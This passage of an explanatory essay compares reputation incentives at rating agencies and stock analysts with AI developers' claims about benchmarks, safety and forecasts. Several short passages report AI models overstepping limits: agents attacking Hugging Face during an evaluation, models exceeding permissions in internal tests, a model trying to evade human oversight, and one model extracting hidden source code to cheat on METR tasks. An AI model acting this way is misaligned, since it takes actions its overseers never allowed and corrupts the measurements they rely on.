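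Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) concluded in *Rating the raters* that concern for reputation can discipline an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. The condition above helps explain why. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.05, honesty is more profitable as long as the gain from dishonesty is below 0.45 times the yearly profit at stake. An agency that earns 9 from ordinary bonds and 1 from complex securities has 10 at stake, so the limit is 4.5. If its ordinary business shrinks to 1, it has only 2 at stake and the limit falls to 0.9, so a gain of 1 would now tempt it.

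In the same model, an agency that depends on complex products is certain to inflate its ratings once its reputation is good enough. Bolton and colleagues describe the result as a cycle in which an agency builds trust through accurate ratings and later exploits it by collecting fees for inflated ones. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of present honesty than it seems, particularly if the agency built it when it could earn less from complex products. In support of the model, Mathis and colleagues showed that, other things being equal, the three main agencies rated a growing share of subprime mortgage securities AAA over eight years.

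### When exposure costs little

These models assume that an agency loses its business once investors catch it inflating its ratings. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), a survey of the research, gives reasons to doubt this. All three leading agencies rated the energy company Enron as investment grade until a few days before it went bankrupt in 2001. Everyone could see the error, yet the stock market value of Moody's rose from $4 billion when it listed its shares in 2000 to about $18 billion by the end of 2005.

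Jeon and Lovo describe one explanation, the "regulatory licence" view. From the 1930s, American regulators increasingly used ratings to decide which bonds banks and other institutions could hold, and how much capital they needed against them. A highly rated bond was therefore cheaper for these institutions to own, even if they doubted the rating. Bond sellers kept paying for ratings as a result, and three agencies held about 95% of the market. On this view, an agency may lose very little even if its bad ratings are certain to be exposed.

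A damaged reputation can even make an agency more generous. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, studied what happened after Standard & Poor's lost its place in a large part of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities because of a procedural mistake. Most of these securities carry ratings from several agencies, so Baghai and Becker could compare Standard & Poor's with its competitors. Standard & Poor's eased its standards relative to its competitors' and regained part of its lost business. In the simple game, the people who believe the forecaster also pay it. Investors believe credit ratings but issuers pay for them, so an agency that has lost business can try to win issuers back at investors' expense.

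*Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) defends the opposite view with a model in which reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments once everyone has adjusted to everyone else's behaviour. Consistent with this, ratings of ordinary corporate bonds proved more reliable in the crisis than ratings of the newer mortgage securities. Investors had had almost a century of corporate bond ratings from which to learn what a given grade meant, but no such experience with the mortgage securities.

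### Star analysts and large investors

A stock analyst's own reputation seems to do more than the employer's to keep forecasts honest. In *The Effectiveness of Reputation as a Disciplinary Mechanism in Sell-Side Research*, Fang and Yasuda (2009) compared the quality of earnings forecasts as conflicts of interest became more severe. They measured an analyst's reputation by whether the analyst had won a place in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual poll of money managers, and a bank's reputation by its standing as an underwriter. At the top banks, as conflicts became more severe, forecasts from analysts who had not won a place got worse relative to other analysts' forecasts, but forecasts from those who had won a place got better.

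One explanation is that stars take their reputation to their next job, while an ordinary analyst at a famous bank benefits from a reputation that others built and can risk damaging it a little. But stars may simply be better analysts. Fang and Yasuda (2013), in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*, found that portfolios based on stars' recommendations beat those based on other analysts' by up to 0.6% a month, for investors who heard the recommendations early. The stars outperformed both before and after they won the award, so the award did not create their advantage. Skill alone would explain why stars forecast better in general, but it less easily explains why their advantage grew where conflicts were worse. That part of the 2009 findings supports the idea that reputation keeps analysts honest.

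Employers can also punish bad work. Research by Oya Altinkiliç, as the Smith School of Business describes it, found that analysts who issued negligent reports, including overly optimistic ones, were less likely to be promoted and more likely to move down. Top banks punished them more than other banks did, which suggests that a bank's reputation has some effect. But a bank that punishes carelessness won't necessarily punish optimism that pleases a client.

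The pressure to be honest also depends on the audience. Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues (2005), in *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research*, examined recommendations on 6,337 companies between 1994 and 2000 by analysts at 16 large investment banks. Institutional investors, such as pension funds and mutual funds, can reward or punish an analyst through the annual poll and their trading commissions, but small investors cannot.

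Analysts issued more favourable recommendations on companies that had existing underwriting ties with their bank, but were more cautious about companies owned largely by institutions. Across the sample, an analyst had a 24% chance of rating a company more favourably than the consensus. A drop of one standard deviation in institutional ownership was associated with a six-percentage-point rise in that chance. Analysts also forecast earnings more accurately for companies with more institutional owners, and reacted faster to bad news about them.

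The pattern could be misleading, because analysts might choose to cover different kinds of companies. Ljungqvist and colleagues found much the same result when they corrected for this choice, and when they looked only at the largest companies in each industry, which big banks can hardly avoid covering. In one of their main comparisons, the 100 largest institutions had more than twice the effect of smaller ones, but another comparison showed no clear difference between the two groups.

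Ljungqvist and colleagues measured each recommendation's optimism relative to the consensus, so their method would not detect inflation that all analysts shared equally. Institutions owned more than half of the average company in the sample, yet only about 3% of recommendations were "sell" or "underperform". Large investors apparently made analysts somewhat more careful, but analysts remained reluctant to recommend selling.

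### What do AI developers have to lose?

For an AI developer, R in the condition has to be the profit that depends on people believing the claim in question. For a rating agency, that might be nearly all of its profit, because it sells little except its opinion. A developer sells access to a model, and customers who no longer trust the developer's risk reports can still find the model useful. They can also check for themselves whether it writes good software. So the profit a developer risks by making a false claim about danger may be a small fraction of its total profit.

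*Rating the raters* implies that a company with other business to protect should be more careful. By that reasoning, Google DeepMind, whose parent company has a huge advertising business, should be more careful than Anthropic, which depends almost entirely on its models. But Google has more at stake only if a scandal about a risk report would hurt its other products, and it seems unlikely that many advertisers would leave over one. Anthropic could lose more from the same scandal because it has built its brand on safety.

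Frequent releases do not by themselves put much more of a developer's money at stake, although they are often assumed to make developers more careful by giving the audience more chances to punish them. A weight of 0.9 a year on future profit is about 0.974 a quarter, and a quarter's profit is a quarter of a year's, so the future profit at stake rises from 9 years' worth to about 9.4. Frequent releases have more effect on the gain from an inflated claim, because if a new model replaces the old one after three months, a claim about the old model has only three months to attract customers. However, a developer can also respond to criticism by saying that its latest model has fixed the problem, and the audience may then forget that the original claim was false.

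Having few rivals can also either strengthen or weaken a developer's reason to be honest. Customers who distrust one leading developer may have only two or three others to choose from, and may not trust those either. Bolton and colleagues note that when one rating agency is caught, its competitor might gain the lost business or investors might punish the whole industry. If competitors gain the business, AI developers have a stronger reason to be honest, because their rivals profit from exposing them. If the whole industry is punished, a careful developer can lose its reputation through someone else's mistake, which makes the reputation less worth protecting.

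The chance of exposure varies greatly among the five kinds of claim. Thousands of users will soon notice if a model is worse at programming than its test scores suggested. They are much less likely to discover that a developer was wrong to say its model had not reached a threshold for helping to make biological weapons. Later events may never show whether some claims were true.

A race between developers makes them think less about the long term. In a version of Bolton and colleagues' model with only two periods, the agency always inflates ratings in the second, because it has no future reputation to protect. It also inflates them in the first unless the second matters enough. A developer that expects the race to end in two years, with one company far ahead, is in a similar position. It may reason that the winner won't need anyone's trust and that the losers won't benefit from it.

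A share sale likewise makes it unusually valuable to be believed at one moment. In Anthropic's offering, a favourable impression that raised the share price by 5% would have been worth about $4 billion to the sellers. Investors' right to sue over a misleading prospectus discourages exaggeration. Since the sale, Anthropic has had public shareholders who can compare its financial forecasts with its results every quarter, much as institutions judge analysts. These shareholders have less reason to check whether its safeguards against biological weapons work, because most of the harm from a failure would fall on other people.

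There is no poll in which informed readers rank the people who write AI developers' risk reports. Developers usually present these reports as the company's work, so a researcher who was right about a danger, or too complacent about it, may move to the next employer with no public record of either. Fang and Yasuda's findings suggest that naming the people responsible for particular judgements would help keep them honest. It would help less if those people owned a lot of the company's stock.

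### A shelved model and a dropped pledge

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In the tests, the model sometimes did things it had no permission to do. Outsiders could not have seen these results at the time, so OpenAI could have released the model with a reassuring description and earned money from it.

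This is good evidence that companies sometimes resist commercial pressure. It is less useful for judging claims that are hard to check, because customers who gave GPT-6.1 Astra access to their files and software might soon have caught it exceeding its permissions. With such a high chance of exposure, even a company that cared only about profit might have decided to wait. OpenAI also had other models to sell in the meantime, which limited the revenue it lost by waiting.

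In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer has the most to lose from pausing when a rival is close behind, so the exception applies when the pledge would be hardest to keep.

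Anthropic announced the change openly, so nobody caught it in a lie. The condition for honesty concerns false claims, and a company can sincerely make a promise and later decide it was a mistake. But someone who relied on the old pledge to predict what Anthropic would do in 2026 would still have been wrong. The change also seems to have done Anthropic little harm, at least with investors, who were eager to buy its shares nine months later. A developer's promises about its future conduct therefore deserve less weight than its statements about the present, unless the developer would lose something specific by changing its mind.

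Yet Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks came after it had dropped the pledge, so the company will evidently accept some delay without a binding promise. Six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause the old policy could have required, so the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a year's delay were necessary for safety.

### Were the penalties too late and too small?

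Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that it would have made no sense for the rating agencies to behave differently before 2008. The penalties were a decade or so away and never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, whereas an agency that refused to take part in the boom would have lost market share at once. Scholl uses this history to criticise a proposal to let AI developers choose their auditors from a group of licensed private firms. His argument can also be applied to developers' claims about their own systems, though he is not writing about those.

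His two points greatly lower the gain needed to make inflating ratings profitable. With δ = 0.9 and an even chance of exposure, the agency does better by staying honest unless inflating its ratings would gain it more than 4.5 years' profit. A ten-year delay in the penalty lowers that threshold to about 1.6 years' profit. If the penalty also takes away only a tenth of the agency's profit, the threshold falls to 0.16 years' profit, or just under two months' worth.

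Scholl's description is more accurate about the penalties for bad ratings than about how soon the errors are exposed. Agencies began downgrading large numbers of mortgage securities in 2007, when the worst-rated ones were at most a couple of years old. Investors learned quickly that the ratings were wrong, but the agencies kept their position in the market. Scholl also mentions the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed after Enron collapsed and its clients deserted it. He adds that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain, and that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000.

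His point about delay applies to some of a developer's claims but not others. If an AI agent deletes a business's files, the business will complain that day and may cancel its contract within weeks. But a mistaken judgement that a model cannot help terrorists might do no visible harm for years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model and perhaps the staff who made the judgement.

The size of the penalty is harder to predict. A developer has competitors eager to take its customers, and no regulation forces anyone to buy its models, whereas regulation supported demand for ratings, so a serious loss of business is more plausible than it was for Moody's. But if governments and large companies come to depend on a few developers, they may hesitate to let one fail, as Scholl says they did with the accountants.

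Scholl's remark about market share applies most directly. The agencies feared losing business to a more generous competitor, and Anthropic's revised policy makes its willingness to pause depend on how close its competitors are. A company also can't lose more than everything it has, so once the possible harm from its most dangerous systems exceeds that amount, the fear of losing its reputation and business gives it no additional reason to be careful about claiming those systems are safe.

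## What happens to claims that cannot soon be checked?

A false claim can damage a reputation only once somebody has checked it. Stock analysts make some claims that investors can check within months and others that take years to check, often in the same report. If the fear of exposure keeps analysts honest, their conflict of interest should most affect the claims that take longest to check.

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, looked for this pattern in about 2,400 sales of new shares by listed US companies between 1989 and 1994. Where the data allowed, they paired the last forecast that the lead underwriter's analyst published before the sale with an unaffiliated analyst's forecast for the same company. The two forecasts had to be made within 60 days of each other, or within a year for long-term growth forecasts,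 which analysts publish less often. Without this pairing, underwriters' analysts might have looked optimistic merely because they covered faster-growing companies.

| What the analyst published | Lead underwriter's analysts | Unaffiliated analysts | When investors could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's earnings, as a share of the share price | 7.04% | 7.09% | Within about a year |
| Next year's earnings, as a share of the share price | 9.88% | 9.80% | Within about two years |
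| Yearly earnings growth over five years | 21.29% | 20.73% | After five years |
| Recommendation, from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell) | 1.74 | 2.10 | No fixed date |

Underwriters' analysts and unaffiliated analysts made practically identical earnings forecasts. Underwriters' analysts predicted slightly faster long-term growth, by an average of 0.56 percentage points. That difference was only borderline significant, though a test based on the typical pair gave a clearer result. Their recommendations differed much more. Unaffiliated analysts said "hold" or worse 39% of the time, compared with only 20% for underwriters' analysts.

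Lin and McNichols offer two explanations. An analyst who flatters a client with a high earnings forecast will be visibly wrong when the company reports its results. A growth forecast takes five years to test, and a recommendation often specifies neither a period nor an expected return, so flattery is safer in both. Alternatively, companies may choose the most optimistic bank, as Michaely and Womack also considered, and banks may disagree mainly about the long term. The gap in recommendations was about two and a half times as wide in the six months before a sale as three years earlier, but either explanation could account for that.

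Investors seem to have interpreted the recommendations correctly. Share prices fell further after a "hold" from an underwriter's analyst than after one from an unaffiliated analyst, which suggests that investors read the underwriter's "hold" as a "sell". They reacted about equally to both groups' "buy" recommendations, and the shares then performed about equally well. By contrast, Michaely and Womack found that among newly listed companies, shares recommended by underwriters' analysts performed much worse than those recommended by unaffiliated analysts. Investors may find it easier to correct for an analyst's bias when they already know the company well.

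### Five years is a long time to be wrong

*The Relation Between Analysts' Forecasts of Long-Term Earnings Growth* (Dechow, Hutton and Sloan, 2000) compared analysts' growth forecasts with what companies went on to earn, whereas Lin and McNichols compared forecasts with each other. Dechow, Hutton and Sloan collected 7,169 forecasts made around 1,179 share sales between 1981 and 1990, and measured earnings growth over the following five years. Analysts had predicted average growth of 16.2% a year, but the companies achieved 5.7%. Over five years, a company earning $1.00 a share would grow to earn $2.12 at the predicted rate, but only $1.32 at the actual rate.

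Analysts may have done even worse than these figures suggest, because the sample left out companies without enough later data, and some of those had probably failed.

Affiliated analysts overestimated growth by 14.4 percentage points a year, compared with 10.3 for unaffiliated analysts. The two groups' companies grew at almost the same rate, so the difference came from the forecasts. Lin and McNichols suspect that part of this gap reflects the kinds of company each group covered, since Dechow and colleagues did not compare the two groups' forecasts for the same companies. Affiliation may therefore add anywhere from half a point to four points to the overestimate.

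This effect, whatever its exact size, is much smaller than the error both groups shared. Unaffiliated analysts may have hoped to win the next share sale for their own banks, so they weren't entirely free of the conflict. But an investor who ignored every underwriter's analyst and trusted the rest would still have expected growth nearly three times as fast as what followed.

The highest growth forecasts were the least reliable. When an affiliated analyst predicted one percentage point more growth, actual growth was on average only about a sixth of a point higher. Affiliated analysts also predicted 6.5 percentage points more growth for each additional 1% of the sale's value that the lead bank earned in fees. Yet the fee explained less than 1% of the variation in their forecast errors, so an investor could not have identified the worst forecasts by looking up the fees.

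Analysts had little reason to correct these errors. Dechow and colleagues note that *Institutional Investor* magazine's criteria for its annual ranking mentioned short-term share performance and the accuracy of annual earnings forecasts, but not long-term growth. Investors had learned what a "hold" from an underwriter meant, but they do not seem to have corrected for errors in growth forecasts whose accuracy nobody would know for five years. The shares returned 12.7% less than the market over five years, and the pattern of returns was consistent with investors having taken the forecasts at face value.

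Checking a forecast soon after it is made doesn't completely remove a client's influence. Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who wanted to please a company's managers followed the managers' guidance too closely when revising short-term forecasts. This made the forecasts less accurate, but on average it helped the analysts' banks win underwriting business. The same analysts were optimistic about the long term. An analyst can therefore please a client by giving a forecast for this year that looks accurate and flattering forecasts for the next five years.

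Claims that take longer to check are more biased, partly because the bias is easier to conceal. Long-term growth is also harder to predict, and a sincerely overoptimistic analyst can go years without a result that forces a correction.

### Who declares the result?

AI developers' claims also differ in how long they take to check. For several of the most important ones, the developer decides both what counts as success and whether it has succeeded.

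| Claim | When the truth arrives | Who declares it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test open to outsiders | Within days or weeks | Anyone who can run the model on the test |
| Score on the developer's private test | Possibly never, for outsiders | The developer |
| Forecast with a date | On that date | Outsiders, if the wording is clear |
| Milestone that the developer has defined | When the developer announces it | The developer |
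| Share of the developer's research led by AI | With each update | The developer |
| Chance of a catastrophe | Possibly never | Nobody, unless it happens |

If the pattern from finance holds, claims near the top of this table should be the least biased. That is hard to confirm because outsiders can measure a developer's errors only in claims they can check. A developer that publishes only uncheckable claims will have no recorded errors.

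### Scores that outsiders can run again

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra and reported that it scored 99.99% on the test. ARC Prize, which created the test, ran the model itself and reported two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

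The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compress long conversations. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort.

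OpenAI's figure was therefore almost exactly right for one way of using the model, but comparing it with the 7.8% scored by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was misleading. Sol earned its 7.8% in the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

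There is a reasonable case for using the higher score, 99.9%, because software developers can use the same OpenAI features, so it may be a better guide to what they could build. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had understated Sol's ability because it did not retain the model's reasoning or compress long conversations. But this second argument applies to both models. If Sol's score also tripled on the games ARC Prize used for its comparison, it would have been about 23%, and the improvement from Sol to Astra would look large but less sudden.

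Other figures changed after OpenAI published them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that Astra's reported rate of hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact, fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later returned to 4.2%. On a difficult mathematics test, the score OpenAI gave for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI also made changes that went against its interest, raising two Anthropic scores on a healthcare test and more than doubling Sol's score on a cybersecurity test, which made Astra's advance look smaller.

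OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that scores often change in the last hours before a launch. This could explain changes in both directions. But when the error rate is only 4.2%, a change of two percentage points can nearly halve it.

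Outsiders also had no way to tell which hallucination figure was right. OpenAI had used a private test, and two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card did not include the number of test items. According to The Next Web, the company Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51% on a different test. This supports OpenAI's claim that Astra was an improvement, but it also shows how little anyone can infer from a single percentage about how often a customer will get a false answer.

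OpenAI used another test of its own to support a claim about safety. In July 2026, its agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did. That is encouraging progress on a known problem, but a developer may be best at fixing the failures its test was built to detect. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* pointed out that OpenAI conceded in the same launch material that Astra sometimes tries to evade human oversight. Within weeks, OpenAI shelved Astra's planned successor for exceeding its permissions in internal tests.

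Terminal-Bench, which tests models on technical work done by typing commands, is a more ordinary example of the gap between a developer's score and an independent one. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 88.0% on version 2.1. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), the model scored between 81% and 83% in the harness that Anthropic used for its own models, which reduced or eliminated its lead over them. The 83% came from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but the 81% came from a reproduction on a public leaderboard, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have pushed the score down.

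A model doesn't always gain much from its own developer's harness. When Terminal-Bench's team ran Claude Opus 4.7 on version 2.1 of the benchmark, the model scored 69.7% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 66.1% in another harness. Each score had a margin of error of 2.7 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the team removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and allowed models eight hours for each of the remaining 66. Two of the removed tasks had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between the latest models, and two others had solutions available online. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested both OpenAI models on the new version in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Astra scored 56% and Sol 37%, so an independent run with the same tool confirmed a large improvement. But Astra scored four points lower than Sol on DeepSWE, another coding test that Artificial Analysis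 ran.

A claim to lead such a test soon goes out of date. In Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, the later GPT-6.2 Astra scores 64.1%, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%.

Independent testers' choices also affect the result. On Artificial Analysis's general index of ability, Astra first scored 61, the same as Sol, the model it replaced, and five points behind Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis soon changed the tests in the index. On the new version, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53, and Sol scored 47. Readers could have concluded that Astra was no better than Sol or that it was clearly better, depending on which version they saw. Artificial Analysis had no launch to promote, but it still had to decide which abilities to count.

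In these examples, developers' scores were a few points too high or rested on a favourable comparison, and outsiders usually found this out within days. Developers can also raise a score in other ways, such as privately testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best result. But a buyer who waited for independent runs on the same harness could avoid much of the problem.

### When the test can no longer measure the model

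Independent checking works less well when a model is too capable for the test or finds a way to cheat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had both problems with GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR then had to decide what to do with these attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on its decision:

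- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts in which the model cheated, it is 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR did not regard any of the estimates as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

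METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other test scores. The conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI, the developer under examination, supplied those scores and had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR could have reported only 11.3 hours, the result of its usual method. By publishing all three figures, it let readers see that they had learned very little about Sol's true limit. A developer that published just one of these figures could have made its model look ordinary or extraordinary without stating anything false.

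### Forecasts with a date

To judge developers' forecasts fairly, a reader should select them by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. One such rule is to include public forecasts by the head of a leading developer, made in 2024 or 2025, about what AI would be able to do by a date before December 2026. Five well-known forecasts meet this rule, but they are probably not typical, because people remember bold forecasts best.

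Dario Amodei made the best-known prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic's prospectus put the figure for September at over 90% of code contributions.

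If these figures count roughly the same thing, Anthropic reached 90% between 8 and 12 months after September 2025, the latest date Amodei gave. His forecast was about code in general, and Anthropic is likely to use its own model more heavily than most companies do, so the forecast missed. But Anthropic also said that Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. By late 2026, someone who had dismissed the forecast and expected little change would have been much further from the truth than someone who had accepted it and added a year.

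Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. That prediction was also wrong. Even in September 2026, ARC Prize, having tested a much stronger model than any available in 2025, said it was not claiming that the model could match people's general ability to learn new skills.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2025 that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that year that could effectively work as a mid-level software engineer. This prediction cannot be scored fairly. By the end of 2025, AI could do many of such an engineer's tasks, but Zuckerberg had not said how many it would have to do or how much supervision it could receive.

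OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would probably bring systems that could produce novel insights. OpenAI says that Sol has solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. Mathematicians can check a proof, so the forecast appears to have come true. However, a much smaller discovery would also have satisfied it, so Altman was very unlikely to be wrong.

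He also announced in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. He presented this as an internal goal that the company might fail to reach, so it was less confident than a forecast. OpenAI says it met the goal on time, but whether it did depends on what counts as a research intern.

Of the five forecasts, one came true, one came true according to the forecaster's own company, two were wrong and one can't be scored. Both wrong forecasts predicted progress too early, as a developer's incentives would suggest, but two misses can't establish a bias. A fair test would need dozens of forecasts with clear conditions, and the heads of AI companies rarely make such forecasts.

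The forecast that proved right was also one of the vaguest. Lin and McNichols found the largest difference between analysts in their recommendations, which are also vague enough that people can dispute what would prove them wrong. A reader who ranked executives by the share of their forecasts that came true would favor those who made the vaguest ones.

### Milestones that the developer declares

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the "automated research intern" goal. It defined this as a system that could, under human direction, complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People would still set the company's research priorities.

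This definition is more modest than the name might suggest. A human intern may need help but can usually notice that a task makes no sense, ask a colleague and learn from the answer over several months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours required human intervention. This does not refute the claim, since human interns need help too, but a strict judge who required the system to finish most tasks alone would have rejected it.

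When Altman announced the goal, he named a date but no test for whether OpenAI had met it. The company could therefore choose a definition after seeing its results. It may have chosen honestly, but outsiders could judge that better if OpenAI had published the definition, a sample of tasks and the required success rate in October 2025. OpenAI could still publish these for its further goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

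A developer has even more freedom with the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. When Astra was released, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era". ARC Prize, which had supplied the most impressive score, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It did not regard the result as proof of AGI by that definition, because its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most problems in the world. OpenAI's launch post quoted a member of ARC Prize calling Astra the best model the organisation had ever tested. A reader who saw only that praise would have thought ARC Prize agreed with Brockman.

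Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. A regularly updated index is more useful than a single milestone, because a company that keeps its method fixed cannot simply choose when to declare success. A consistent overestimate could make the figures too high, but it would not by itself create such a steep rise.

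Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate AI's contribution to its research. If newer models give more generous ratings than older ones did, the index will rise without any change in the work. The index could also rise without people doing less. Suppose staff still lead 100 projects and Claude begins leading 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted. If each project has equal weight, the index will show Claude leading 26% of the research. Outsiders would need to see how Anthropic weights different kinds of work to know how much its research has sped up.

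In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also published in September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam questioned the idea of runaway progress. In his reading, AI's performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. If so, the companies' announcements about automated research overstate how quickly the models are improving at it.

Flat scores and a rising share of work led by AI could both be accurate. Staff often take time to trust a new tool, so they may hand over more work to models that have not become much better at the hardest tasks. Also, Naam's evidence concerns OpenAI, while the index measures work at Anthropic. His criticism is a good reason to distinguish how much a company uses AI from how capable the AI is, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's figure is wrong. An outside team could help settle this by rating a random sample of Anthropic's projects from February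 and August without knowing which month each came from.

### Outside experts guessed too low

One response to developers' conflicts of interest is to rely on outside experts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, and has compared the experts' predictions with later results. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

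This finding concerns performance on tests, and models can improve faster on tests than at ordinary work. The experts may turn out to be closer to the truth about AI's effects on employment or scientific discovery. Some of them must also have predicted faster progress than the median forecast. But outsiders can check claims about test scores more quickly than any other type, and the typical expert still guessed too low.

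ARC Prize made a similar mistake. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected AI to need many more moves than people to work out an unfamiliar game, even when the AI succeeded. Astra, using the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had designed the games, tested hundreds of people on them and had no model to sell, yet it misjudged one of the main things it had set out to measure. It reported the error itself.

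Outsiders can underestimate progress for reasons unrelated to money. They usually see a model only when the developer releases it, months after staff start using it. People who have watched earlier predictions fail may also expect new ones to fail, and an expert who agrees with a company's dramatic forecast risks looking gullible. These factors can lead many independent experts to err in the same direction, so averaging their answers will not remove the error.

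The unaffiliated analysts whom Dechow and colleagues studied also shared an error, though theirs was too much optimism. An AI developer's financial interest is a good reason to doubt that its forecasts will come true on time, but not to assume that the typical outside expert is right. In 2026, someone who replaced the developers' forecasts with that expert's would have expected too little progress.

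## Do outside checkers help when the party they check chooses and pays them?

Experts who judge AI without examining the model can be as wrong as the developers, so a checker who can examine it seems better. But the developer usually decides whether to give the checker access, and often pays for the work. Under the licensing plan that Scholl criticised, each developer would also pick its own auditor from an approved group.

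A company may choose its outside checker, pay it, and decide how much of the result the public sees. These powers often go together, but a company can have one without the others. A learner driver pays for the driving test but can't choose the examiner or hide a fail from the licensing office, so the fee gives the examiner little reason to be lenient. If learners could choose their examiners, those who passed everybody would soon attract the most learners. And if learners could take the test with several examiners and report only a pass, some bad drivers would get licenses even if the examiners were strict.

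### How honest raters produce an inflated grade

Rating shopping means seeking several assessments and publishing only the most favourable. Suppose a bond deserves a BB, one grade below investment grade. Each of three agencies has a 50% chance of rating it correctly, a 25% chance of rating it BBB and a 25% chance of rating it B. Their errors are independent, and none of the agencies is biased. If the seller hires one agency and publishes its rating regardless of the result, the bond has a 25% chance of being rated investment grade.

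Now suppose the seller asks all three agencies for a grade and publishes only the highest. The chance that none of them says BBB is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, so the bond has a 58% chance of being published with an inflated, investment-grade rating. The published grade is too low only if all three agencies say B, which happens less than 2% of the time.

| Agencies asked | Published grade too high | Published grade too low | Average inflation |
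|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | None |
| 3 | 58% | 2% | 0.56 of a grade |
| 5 | 76% | 0.1% | 0.76 of a grade |
| 10 | 94% | Almost never | 0.94 of a grade |

Nobody in this example lied, so a penalty for dishonest raters would change nothing. Investors who saw all three grades could average them and get closer to the truth than with one grade. Investors who saw only the best grade, but knew that every seller had asked three agencies, could correct for this by subtracting about half a grade. If they didn't know how many agencies the seller had asked, they couldn't tell how much to subtract.

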